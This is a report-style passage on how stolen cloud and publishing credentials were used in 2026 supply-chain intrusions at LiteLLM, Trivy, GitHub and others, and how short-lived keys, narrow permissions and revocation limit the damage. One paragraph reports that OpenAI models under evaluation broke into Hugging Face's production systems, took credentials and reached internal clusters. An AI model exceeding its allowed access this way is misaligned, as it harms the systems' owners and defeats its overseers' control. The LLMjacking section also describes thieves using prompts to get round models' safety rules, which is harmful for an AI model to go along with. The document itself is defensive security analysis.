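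Decoy keys also attract some thieves more than others. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making more convincing decoys, argues that a skilled attacker can recognise a decoy AWS key by its generic user name and settings, because real keys carry names that fit the organisation's systems. Such an attacker would leave the decoy alone and never appear in the results. And because a typical decoy refuses nearly every request, the results can't show what the thieves who do use it would have done with a key that had more permissions.

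Some of the people who check a planted key may not be thieves. The machine that ran TruffleHog in Codatus' study checked each key once and did nothing more with it, as either a researcher or a criminal might.

Responders' logs have the opposite weakness: they mostly record attackers who are easy to notice. TeamPCP used well-known tools and named some of the things it created "massive-exfil" and the like. Wiz says the group preferred speed to stealth. A careful thief who logged in once and copied a single file would be much harder to find.

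A researcher could combine the two methods by putting decoy keys on an isolated machine, running a real malicious package there and waiting for its operators to try the keys. None of the studies above did this. If the decoys included tokens for Hugging Face and Weights & Biases, the experiment could also show whether thieves are interested in those services.

### Running AI models at the owner's expense

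Security companies use the word LLMjacking for running language models on someone else's account. Providers charge for each use, so the account's owner pays for whatever the thief runs. This is the most common use of stolen keys in the recent studies.

Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024) that thieves who hijacked cloud accounts had traditionally used them to mine cryptocurrency or send spam, but that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, had become one of their main targets within six months. He described a business in which someone runs a chat service for paying subscribers and uses a hijacked account to generate the replies. Much of the conversation on a key that Permiso had planted was harmless sexual roleplay, but some of it involved child sexual abuse.

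According to Wiz's *LLMjacking for roleplaying campaign*, the thieves checked which models an account could use and asked Amazon for access to others, giving invented business reasons. They then ran the models with prompts meant to get around their safety rules.

Permiso published its key on GitHub on 25 June 2024. AWS noticed and told the company the same day, SC Media reports, but the thieves' heavy use of AI models came about six weeks later, in early August. AWS had put the key under a restrictive policy on 1 August, but that policy didn't cover Bedrock at the time. The six weeks can't be compared directly with the ten seconds in hrbrmstr's study to show that thieves have become faster, because the study's figure is the time to a first test request, not to sustained use by paying customers.

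Some thieves sell access instead of using it themselves. CTFIoT's *LLMjacking*, a bilingual copy of a report by the security company Sysdig, describes a relay server that gave other people access to hijacked accounts. The thieves also had a script that could check keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock, but not for any model hub or experiment tracker.

The trade has since become more organised. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in December 2025 and January 2026 in which three connected groups found, tested and sold access to AI services. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, all against services that their owners had left exposed to the internet, so the figure is weak evidence about stolen keys. But sellers who already have customers for access to exposed services could presumably sell them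 access through stolen keys too.

The cost to a victim depends on the account's limits. Cabra cites an estimate that an unnoticed thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges. That figure assumes bad conditions and shouldn't be read as a typical loss.

Thieves also want computing hardware. In a case that Sysdig investigated, an intruder found AWS keys in public buckets and used them to take control of 19 identities in the account, run AI models, including ones from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, and start machines with graphics processors for training. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder was running code in the account eight minutes after taking the keys. The intruder tried and failed to start a very large machine, then got a smaller one running that would have cost the victim $23,600 a month if nobody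 had noticed.

A hijacked service can harm people other than its owner. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that intruders on its decoy AI systems ran AI agents that attacked live systems elsewhere. The victims of those attacks might well mistake the owner of the hijacked service for the attacker.

### Extortion, mining and infected packages

Copied data can be worth more than computing time. TeamPCP once listed about 4,000 stolen private repositories for sale. Wiz also tracked a group it calls JINX-0163, which mainly targets the accounts that programs use. In one of the most serious cases, the group broke into one service account at a company with a cloud platform for AI development and then stole thousands of secrets, including customers' credentials. Several of the group's victims later received threats, made under another name, to publish their data unless they paid. Wiz has only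 moderate confidence that the same people sent them.

Cryptocurrency mining continues alongside these newer uses. Wiz found miners on machines that customers of several cloud providers were using to run AI models. One miner displayed a false message about a training job that an administrator could easily mistake for a colleague's work.

Publishing tokens are the most useful to thieves who want more keys, because each newly infected package gives them another set of developers to steal from. TeamPCP used a token stolen through Trivy to infect LiteLLM, and the infected releases exposed a token for Telnyx, SecurityWeek reports.

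Other people were running modified versions of TeamPCP's self-spreading program within days after TeamPCP published its code in May. A developer whose token is stolen in one of these campaigns may therefore face several groups, even if none of them took part in the first theft.

### Whether thieves look for models and training data

None of these accounts describes a thief who searched for model weights or training data. Wiz lists source code, settings, databases, buckets and secrets among the targets of the March thefts but doesn't mention models. JINX-0163 had access to an AI development platform and took secrets. The intruder in Sysdig's case used stolen machines to train a model but isn't reported to have copied one. Sysdig's earlier report mentions extracting training data only as a possible motive.

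The clearest sign of interest in stored models is malware code that searches for them. JFrog found such code in one of the malicious Hugging Face models it discovered in November 2026, but it found no real victims.

This lack of evidence isn't strong evidence that thieves leave models alone. Cloud companies don't record every download from a bucket by default, and Wiz reminds its readers to turn those logs on. Without them, a victim may know that a thief got into the account but not which files the thief copied. A thief who copies an entire bucket also takes any checkpoints in it, perhaps without knowing or caring what they are. Wiz reports bulk copying from buckets but doesn't say what the buckets contained.

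The experiments can't show whether thieves use stolen keys to take models, either. Most of the planted keys gave access to nothing, and none of the studies reports making a convincing model file available through one, so a thief looking for a model would have found nothing to take.

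## Intrusions traced from one machine or key

A decoy key gives no access to real systems, so only investigations of real intrusions can show how far a thief gets with a working key. The best accounts draw on the victim's logs. Others come from outside researchers who used public records, and some of the largest figures come from extortionists who were trying to sell data.

### Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx

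The thefts that reached LiteLLM in March 2026 began with one token at Aqua Security, the company behind the Trivy scanner. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub in late February and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and rotated its credentials, but some of the old ones kept working. According to SecurityWeek, the team did not revoke them all at once. An intruder who still has one working credential can sometimes use it to read the new ones as the owner saves them.

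On 19 March, the intruder used the remaining access to publish an infected version of Trivy and alter two related tools that many projects run in their GitHub jobs. Projects usually request such a tool by a version label, and anyone with enough access to the tool's repository can move the label to different code. The intruder moved nearly all of the labels to malicious code, so pipelines ran it without any change by their owners. The genuine scan ran afterwards and produced its normal output.

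Aqua contained the attack within about three hours. But on 22 March, after Aqua had tried twice to shut the intruder out, infected Trivy images appeared on Docker Hub and some of Aqua's internal repositories became public. Aqua reports no sign of harm to its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems that share no secrets with the open-source project.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how a scanner could have reached the company's publishing keys. Every step of LiteLLM's pipeline, from tests to publishing, shared one environment, and its variables included long-lived keys for PyPI and two stores of container images. The pipeline also installed the scanner, Trivy, without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff think an infected copy ran during a scan and read the keys. The attackers then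 uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline.

Outside researchers could not confirm this route. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that in every sampled run from the pipeline's logs for 19 to 24 March, the scanning job had installed a clean version of Trivy. LiteLLM's GitHub jobs did not use the altered tools either. Boost suspects that a developer or some other job downloaded the infected program directly. The same group attacked both projects within five days, which makes a connection likely, but nobody has publicly identified the machine where the theft happened.

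Boost counted over 230 secrets that the scanning job could access. They included a Hugging Face token and keys for PyPI, GitHub, three cloud companies, production databases and dozens of language-model providers. The count is somewhat too high because the list also contains ordinary settings, such as the name of a cloud region, but a security scan needs very few of these secrets.

Besides publishing two bad releases, the thieves controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, perhaps through one of the GitHub tokens on that list. In just over three minutes, they used it to make 70 of the company's private repositories public. These included production systems for several business customers and a program for creating licence keys, along with its private key. Boost found a GitHub event record for each of the 70 changes, all under Dholakia's account, which is strong evidence that they happened. Dholakia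 and Jaff's description of the attack doesn't mention the changes.

Other people's stolen logins may have helped hide the attack. A researcher posted a public warning about the malware on GitHub, and Dholakia's account closed it 61 minutes later. Meaningless thank-you messages from 123 accounts then buried it. Most of the accounts were more than two years old, and many belonged to people with real names and careers. Boost believes infostealers had stolen the owners' login sessions, though the attackers could also have bought old accounts. At least 89 of the accounts had posted similar messages under a warning about Trivy.

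Telnyx was the next victim. Telnyx (2026) confirmed that two unauthorised versions of its Python library appeared on PyPI on 27 March and that its telephone platform was unaffected. According to Wiz, the attacker had Telnyx's PyPI token and bypassed its release pipeline. A typing error stopped the malware in the first version from running, and a working version followed 16 minutes later. According to BeyondMachines, Endor Labs judged that the token most likely came from the LiteLLM theft. This is an inference from the timing and the shared culprit, so the evidence for the last link in the chain is weaker than for the first, which Aqua investigated in its own systems.

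### LiteLLM's unrevoked key

The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, is much better documented, because the company published a full account two days later. The attack began with Agent Platform, an experimental service that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. On 27 May, a settings file containing the service's master key went into a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but Wang reports that they never revoked the master key.

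The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. The service used one from the command-line login of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with no added limits, although LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents with narrow permissions. On 10 October, an unidentified intruder entered the service with the master key and took the token, which gave owner-level access to every repository. GitHub asks owners for a second factor again before some sensitive actions, but not when they use that kind of token.

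The intruder then ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to extract the available secrets, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer privileges. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the jobs ran from 22:11 to 22:12 UTC on 10 October, and the intruder deleted their records within minutes. The intruder used other stolen tokens to get into more internal systems, looking mainly for keys to language-model providers.

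The published timeline then has a gap of more than ten days:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08–11:08 | The intruder switches off protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected container images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The intruder deletes records of the release jobs |
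| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The intruder could have done all of this with the owner's token alone. Wang thinks the intruder also used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. The intruder first proposed the change to the release pipeline in the usual way, but only a few people could approve it, so the intruder then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction.

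Publishing normally required an engineer to start the release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could publish. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The relaxed rule made this easier but probably didn't change the outcome, since the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the rule entirely.

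After the March attack, LiteLLM began replacing its stored PyPI key with short-lived credentials for the pipeline. In October the intruder didn't need a PyPI key, because the pipeline published the malware.

LiteLLM's account is more believable because LiteLLM had the logs and included embarrassing details. The account replaced earlier status updates that turned out to be partly wrong. It is still unclear when the intruder found the master key. They might have copied it in May and waited, or found it only days before using it.

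During the cleanup, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It also decided to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the intruder had touched.

### GitHub's internal repositories

GitHub lost code through one employee's computer. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that on 18 May the company found a malicious extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, on an employee's device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as version 18.95.0 of Nx Console.

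According to ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension*, the Nx Console team traced the malicious version to a break-in on one of its developers' systems. That break-in followed an attack that infected TanStack, a widely used open-source JavaScript library, and the malicious version of Nx Console then reached an employee at another company.

The extension took developer secrets and access tokens from the employee's device, according to Sophos, which relied partly on press reports. GitHub has not said which secret gave access to the repositories. The thieves claimed to have copied about 3,800 repositories, and GitHub called the figure "directionally consistent" with its investigation. The repositories contained proprietary source code and internal settings.

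GitHub found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' repositories, though some of GitHub's internal repositories contain excerpts from customers' support conversations. It began replacing its most important secrets the same day. Eight days later it announced that it was also replacing the key that proves updates to GitHub Enterprise Server are genuine. Customers run that product on their own machines, so administrators had to install the new public key before receiving updates. GitHub described the key change as a precaution and reported no forged updates.

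A theft at the password company 1Password in November 2026 wasn't a machine-learning case, but it shows that an intruder can use a GitHub account to reach more than code. *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* (Hanson, 2026) describes how the intruder used an employee's account to put malicious code on the company's servers and download records about some of its customers. The intruder also copied private source code and broke into the system that builds 1Password's software. The company says the intruder couldn't reach customers' encrypted password vaults. It hasn't disclosed how the intruder got into the employee's account.

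### The European Commission's cloud account

The infected Trivy scanner also led to a theft from the European Commission, which hosts its public websites on AWS. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports that the thieves took an AWS key on 19 March. CERT-EU, which responds to security incidents at EU institutions, has "high confidence" that they got in through Trivy.

Five days later, the Commission's security staff received alerts about unusual network traffic and possible misuse of Amazon's services. The Commission revoked the access the next day. By then the thieves had copied 340 gigabytes of data (about 92 gigabytes compressed), including names, email addresses and the text of emails. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March. It is unclear whether ShinyHunters took part in the break-in or only in the extortion.

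Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) quotes CERT-EU's finding that the thieves had management rights, which might have let them enter other Commission AWS accounts. Investigators found no sign that they did. This is one of the best-supported cases of a stolen cloud key leading directly to stolen data, because a public body investigated the theft and the thieves released what they took.

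### Mercor

A theft at Mercor was linked to the March attack on LiteLLM. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack, and it had hired outside investigators (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

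The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but don't establish the total. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions. The public record also doesn't show how Lapsus$ got the data, leaving a missing step between a malicious LiteLLM release and Mercor's databases. A stolen cloud key would explain it, but no published evidence identifies one.

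The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four terabytes as something Mercor found, although its breakdown of the data comes from court filings and the thieves. According to that breakdown, the data consist of:

- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents

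Most of it would therefore be recordings and documents about people. The smaller part may matter more to AI companies, because it might reveal how they choose and label training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Both customers took the risk seriously, but that doesn't establish that a thief had their training methods.

### A service account at an AI platform

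Wiz is the only source for a larger theft of secrets, from an unnamed cloud platform for AI development. The extortion group JINX-0163 got into a single Google Cloud service account, then took thousands of secrets from several of the company's projects. Google Cloud customers use projects to separate their resources and can give each one its own permissions. Either the service account already had access to several projects, or the intruders found secrets in one project that gave them access to others. Wiz doesn't say which, or how the intruders got into the account.

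Because the secrets included customers' credentials, a researcher who had given the platform a cloud key could have lost it without any malware on their own computer. Wiz doesn't report how many of the secrets still worked or how many customers lost one.

In other cases, according to Wiz, JINX-0163 obtained a full inventory of an organisation's secrets from one account with too many permissions or from an exposed state file. Tools that set up cloud systems use state files to record what they have built, and these files can include passwords.

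### Supercomputers in 2020

Intruders used stolen logins to move between research computers long before the current attacks on AI tools. In May 2020, computing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took supercomputers offline after break-ins. One of these machines was ARCHER in Edinburgh, then the UK's national research supercomputer. The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that the attackers had moved from one centre to another with stolen SSH credentials.

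Scientists often have accounts at several centres, so a key or password stolen at one may work at another. EGI described two sets of attacks, one in which the intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and another whose purpose was unknown. ARCHER's operators replaced every user's password and SSH key before reopening it.

### PCPJack

PCPJack automates this kind of movement for modern clusters. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a self-spreading program that the company found on 28 April 2026. It enters through vulnerable websites and cloud services exposed to the internet, collects secrets from the machine and uses some of them to look for others. It also deletes any TeamPCP malware it finds and reports the deletion to its operator. SentinelOne thinks a former member of TeamPCP could be responsible but has no direct evidence.

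The program has a separate method for each type of system. On Kubernetes, it uses the service account token inside a container to list the cluster's other containers and tries to collect secrets from each one. If the token doesn't allow this, the program can still copy any secrets the token can read. It then tries to break out of the container onto the host machine. With SSH keys, it searches the user's saved connections for other computers and tries the keys on them.

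The program also searches for clusters that run Ray, software that many machine-learning teams use to spread training over several computers. If a Ray cluster accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it, the program submits one that steals credentials and installs another copy of the program. It could therefore spread from one vulnerable web server to the machines that train models on the same network, even if the server holds no key for them.

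On the same server, SentinelOne found a second collection of tools that also looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Neither collection mined cryptocurrency, which is unusual for malware of this type. The evidence shows what the program can do in a cluster, but SentinelOne names no victims, so it is unclear how far the program has got in a real attack.

### Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained control of one data-processing worker, took cloud and cluster credentials, and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. It accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. When it published this account on 16 July, it didn't yet know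 which model was responsible and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

### OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026

The attack on TanStack that eventually reached GitHub also affected two leading developers of AI models. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware ran on two employees' devices. From there, the thieves reached a few of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found that the thieves had taken "limited credential material" but no other information or code. It has no evidence that anyone used the stolen credentials or reached its production systems, customer data or intellectual property.

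The repositories also contained the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine. A criminal could use one to try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI began replacing the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It found no malware signed with the old ones. OpenAI had been introducing settings that would have blocked the infected package, but the two devices hadn't received them yet.

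The attack on Mistral, a French company, spread to users through malicious versions of its official libraries, which attackers published on PyPI and npm on 11 and 12 May. Each set stayed online for a few hours. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. When a user loaded the PyPI version on Linux, it started a program that collected credentials. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device and reports no impact on the company's "global infrastructure". Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, two days after the malicious releases were removed.

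TeamPCP claimed a much larger theft. According to TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, the group offered what it described as Mistral's repositories for $25,000 and threatened to release them for free if nobody paid. The claim was unverified. Mistral's advisory doesn't rule it out, because code can be copied from a developer's device without affecting the company's infrastructure.

### Whether anyone has taken a frontier model

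No thief is known to have obtained a frontier company's unreleased model weights through any of these intrusions. OpenAI's finding about intellectual property presumably covers its models, but Mistral doesn't mention weights.

Weights have leaked in other ways, and in two cases the source seems to have been someone with permission to use the model. Meta's first Llama model appeared on file-sharing networks in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models.

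Stolen keys could produce the same result. One leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models at a prominent AI company, but security researchers found it, and there is no public evidence that a thief used it. The Mercor theft may have come closest to the frontier companies' secrets, and the secrets at risk there would be their data and methods.

### Which intrusions become public

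Investigators can describe only the intrusions that someone notices, and TeamPCP made its own easy to notice. On the morning of 24 March, the group hinted on its Telegram channel at a new attack, and Boost's researchers started looking for the target. After taking over Dholakia's GitHub account, the group wrote the taunt "teampcp owns BerriAI" on 15 repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM.

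In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder had an owner's access for more than ten days and stole secrets from several systems. LiteLLM learned of this only after an infected release appeared in public and an outside researcher reported it. A thief who wanted only to copy private code could have done so on 10 October and left, and might have escaped notice.

| Intrusion | First known access | Discovery | What revealed it |
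| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | 19 March | 24 March | Alerts about cloud use and network traffic |
| GitHub | Not published | 18 May | GitHub's own detection |
| Hugging Face | A weekend in July | Within days | AI-assisted monitoring |
| LiteLLM, October | 10 October | 21 October | The malicious release |
| 1Password | Not published | 19 November | The company's security team |

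These intervals probably understate how long intruders usually go unnoticed, because thefts that nobody has discovered can't appear in the table.

A victim that discovers an intrusion may also keep it secret. Extortionists can still expose it by publishing what they took, though the Commission announced its breach on 27 March, a day before ShinyHunters released the data. Breach-notification laws in Europe and the United States mostly protect people whose personal data a company has lost, so a company that lost only a model or a set of keys may have no duty to tell the public. Companies that do disclose a breach choose which details to include. People who relied on Dholakia and Jaff's account of the March attack would not have known about the 70 exposed repositories without Boost's work.

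The published cases probably also exaggerate how far a typical stolen key leads, because investigators have nothing to write about when a thief tries a key, finds one empty bucket and gives up. CloudSEK's list of more than 2,500 organisations exposed by the March attack on LiteLLM does not show how many such cases followed. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* notes that CloudSEK reconstructed who had been exposed and did not prove that thieves had broken into any of them. Only a few organisations have publicly described a loss, but this does not show that serious damage is rare, because others may have been harmed without saying so.

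## How well short-lived keys, narrow permissions and revocation work

Most of the intruders in these cases logged in with a secret that should have stopped working earlier, or one that permitted far more than its job required. Defenders can fix both problems in advance, and can also watch for stolen keys in use or slow the copying of large files. Waiting a few days before installing new package versions prevents many infections, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a key they already have.

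### Identity federation and Trusted Publishers

An automated job that publishes software has to prove its identity. The older method is to store a long-lived key where the job can read it. Identity federation removes the need for a stored key. One service, such as GitHub, signs a statement identifying the running job, and another service checks the statement and returns a short-lived credential.

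PyPI calls its version Trusted Publishing. PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) presented it as a way to publish packages without sharing long-lived passwords or tokens with outside systems. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange:

1. A maintainer registers a publisher with PyPI, for example a GitHub repository and the file that defines its release job.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the file.
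3. PyPI verifies the signature and compares the token with the registration.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an API token that lasts 15 minutes and works for every project registered to that publisher.
5. The job uploads the package with the API token.

For GitHub, PyPI also checks the repository owner's permanent ID number, so nobody can publish by taking over an abandoned username. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that GitLab users don't have this protection. If a GitLab group disappears and a stranger creates one with the same name, PyPI will accept the stranger's identity tokens.

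Projects have published over a million files to PyPI with this method, according to a Python Enhancement Proposal. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports that npm and crates.io, the package services for JavaScript and Rust, also support it. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the March thefts.

### How much time a thief has

PyPI argues that a thief can use a long-lived token much later, even if the owner never notices the theft, whereas a short-lived one is useful only at once. A simple rule makes the difference measurable:

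usable time = the earlier of expiry and revocation − first use

All three times are measured from the theft, and a negative result means the thief gets nothing. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the thieves were testing AWS keys about 4.5 hours after the infected release appeared. The first three rows below apply the rule to that delay, and the last row uses the ten-second delay from the decoy servers.

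| Stolen secret | Revocation | First use | Usable time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour credential | None | 4.5 hours | None (it expired 3.5 hours earlier) |
| Key that never expires | None | 4.5 hours | Unlimited |
| Key that never expires | After 24 hours | 4.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| One-hour credential | None | 10 seconds | Almost an hour |

The one-hour rows assume that the thief took the credential as soon as the service issued it. A thief who takes it 40 minutes later has only 20 minutes to use it.

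In many cases, the delay between a secret's exposure and its use was long enough for expiry to help. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* reports that TeamPCP used the token behind the March attack on Trivy three weeks after stealing it, and the intruder in LiteLLM's October attack used a master key that had been public for months. A one-hour credential would have expired before either attacker used it. But these attackers could wait because the secrets didn't expire. If most secrets lasted an hour, attackers would have a good reason to automate the next step, as some already do.

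The rule also covers only the stolen credential. A thief who uses an administrator's credential for one minute may be able to create a permanent key, which needs a separate calculation.

### How thieves got round short lifetimes

The simplest way is to stay on the machine and take each new credential, as the October LiteLLM malware could.

The attack on TanStack, the JavaScript library whose infected releases later led to the theft at GitHub, shows that an attacker doesn't need access for long. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. TanStack used npm's form of trusted publishing, and the malware took the identity token from the build machine's memory, without stealing an npm token.

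The attacker first planted files in a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. According to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026), a release job loaded those files at 19:15:44, and the first malicious packages appeared at 19:20:39. That took less than five minutes, so even a token that expired after 15 minutes would have lasted long enough for the attack. Wiz found the same technique in other TeamPCP malware from April and May.

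PyPI tells maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". It recommends building the package in one job and publishing it in another that has as few steps as possible. Malware in the build job then can't reach the identity token, but it could still alter the package before the second job uploads it. Trusted Publishing doesn't check for such changes.

PyPI also lets a project require a person to approve each release. This requirement would probably have stopped a fully automated attack like the one on TanStack, provided the approver noticed something was wrong. It didn't stop the October attack on LiteLLM, where the intruder started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

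In March, the thieves used a stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM from outside its pipeline. Trusted Publishing would have blocked this method if LiteLLM had also deleted its old tokens. In October, the intruder had to take over the pipeline instead, which is harder and leaves more traces, but still managed it in about an hour and a half.

### Narrow permissions

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, and narrow permissions limit what the thief can do with it. For instance, a thief with a fine-grained Hugging Face token for one private model can't use it to copy the owner's other private models unless the platform has a bug.

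Evidence from real attacks mostly shows the harm done by broad tokens. Wiz found that TeamPCP used administrator tokens at several victims to remove protections on code and then insert malicious changes. If LiteLLM's experimental agent service had held a narrow token instead of an owner's, the October intruder could have used it to propose a malicious change but not to switch off the rules for approving it.

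Automated jobs need separate identities for the same reason. If twenty training jobs share one cloud identity, it must have every permission that any of them needs, and a thief who gets into one job gets all those permissions. PyPI advises against registering Google Cloud's default service accounts as publishers, because Google gives a default account to every new service. Anyone who controlled one of those services could then publish the package.

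In at least one case, limited access probably contained a theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest safety report, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key in April through a flaw in a data collection platform. They could use several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but they didn't get the models' weights or any customer data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The key gave the contractors more access than they should have had, but unauthorized use of a model through a service is a much smaller loss than theft of its weights.

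Narrowing old permissions takes time. After a theft in May 2026, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reviewed 280 apps connected to its GitHub account, removed several and reduced the permissions of others. It also set up a token broker, a program that issues a short-lived credential with narrow permissions whenever a job needs one.

### Keys held in hardware

A hardware security key is a small device that keeps a cryptographic key inside it and uses it to answer a website's login request. The answer works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Malware also can't copy the key the way it can copy a text file. A hardware key would therefore stop most thieves who had only a password from an infostealer log.

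Second factors do much less against stolen tokens than against stolen passwords. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required a second factor from everyone who publishes packages. Thieves still published the malicious March releases of LiteLLM, because they had an API token and didn't need to log in.

Organisations can shorten the gap by asking users to present the device again. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends requiring a hardware key for access to a valuable model's weights, either at every sensitive action or after a short period, such as 60 seconds, since the last check. Anthropic requires privileged cloud users to log in again every hour, according to its February 2026 risk report. Under the rule above, a thief who copies a session would have at most a minute with RAND's 60-second interval and an hour with Anthropic's. Few researchers would accept a check every minute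 for ordinary work.

Anthropic also rejects requests to sensitive systems from outside approved networks, even if the credential is valid. Only devices it manages can log in to systems that hold model weights. These controls should stop a thief who copies a credential and uses it from a rented server. They wouldn't necessarily stop malware that sends requests from the victim's machine, as the TanStack malware did. Anthropic describes what the controls are for but gives no results of tests against stolen tokens.

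### Why deleting the file is not enough

Owners often respond to a leaked key by first deleting the file that contains it, but only revoking the key makes existing copies useless. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 520 skills, or add-ons for AI agents, that leaked credentials. After the researchers' warnings, the owners of 107 repositories removed keys written into the code, but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks, the copies that other people had made.

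Demir and colleagues tracked working keys on public websites across nine snapshots of the web. The keys stayed exposed for 12 months on average, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month.

Some services revoke keys without waiting for the owner. All PyPI tokens begin with the same few characters, so GitHub can recognise them in public code and report them to PyPI, which cancels them. This works well when someone publishes a token by accident, but not when a thief steals one and keeps it out of public code.

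### Which to do first: isolate the machine or revoke the key

Victims should revoke stolen keys and tokens as early as possible, because the thief can use them until then. In 2026, however, some attackers gave victims a reason to wait. Wiz reports that TeamPCP's later malware came with wipers, programs that erase data, and that revoking a stolen token could trigger them.

Responders should therefore isolate an infected machine before they revoke its secrets. Disconnecting it from the network stops the malware from sending out more data and may keep it from detecting that a token no longer works. Malware could also erase files when it loses its connection, so it is safer to pause the machine, or to switch it off if the owner doesn't need the evidence in its memory. Responders can then revoke the secrets from a clean computer.

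This takes minutes for one laptop but could take hours for a cluster with hundreds of running jobs. The cluster's owner may then have to choose between losing data on some machines and letting the thief use the keys for longer. If the thief is already copying a private model and the machine has good backups, revoking the keys first could be better.

### What a complete rotation covers

Grafana Labs was one of the victims of the TanStack attack. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), its build machines ran the malware at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, within a minute and a half of the first malicious release. Staff rotated the credentials they thought had leaked, but missed one.

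| Time in May (UTC) | Event | Time since the theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11th, 19:21 | Malware takes credentials | – |
| 14th, 07:21 | A thief first uses the missed credential | 60 hours |
| 14th, 13:28 | The thief starts copying repositories | 66 hours |
| 15th, 20:57 | The thief publishes a ransom demand | 98 hours |
| 16th, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand | 109 hours |
| 16th, 19:33 | Grafana finishes disabling the credentials it knows are affected | 120 hours |

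By the usable-time rule, the thief had about 60 hours, which was enough to copy all of Grafana's repositories. A credential that lasted a day would have expired long before the thief first used it. The best argument for short-lived credentials is that they stop working even if somebody misses one during revocation.

A complete rotation has to cover more than the files on the infected machine:

- every secret that the malware could have read there, including those in memory and the refresh tokens that renew others
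- every secret that someone could have reached with the first group
- any credentials that the thief created
- any settings that the thief changed to let an outside account in

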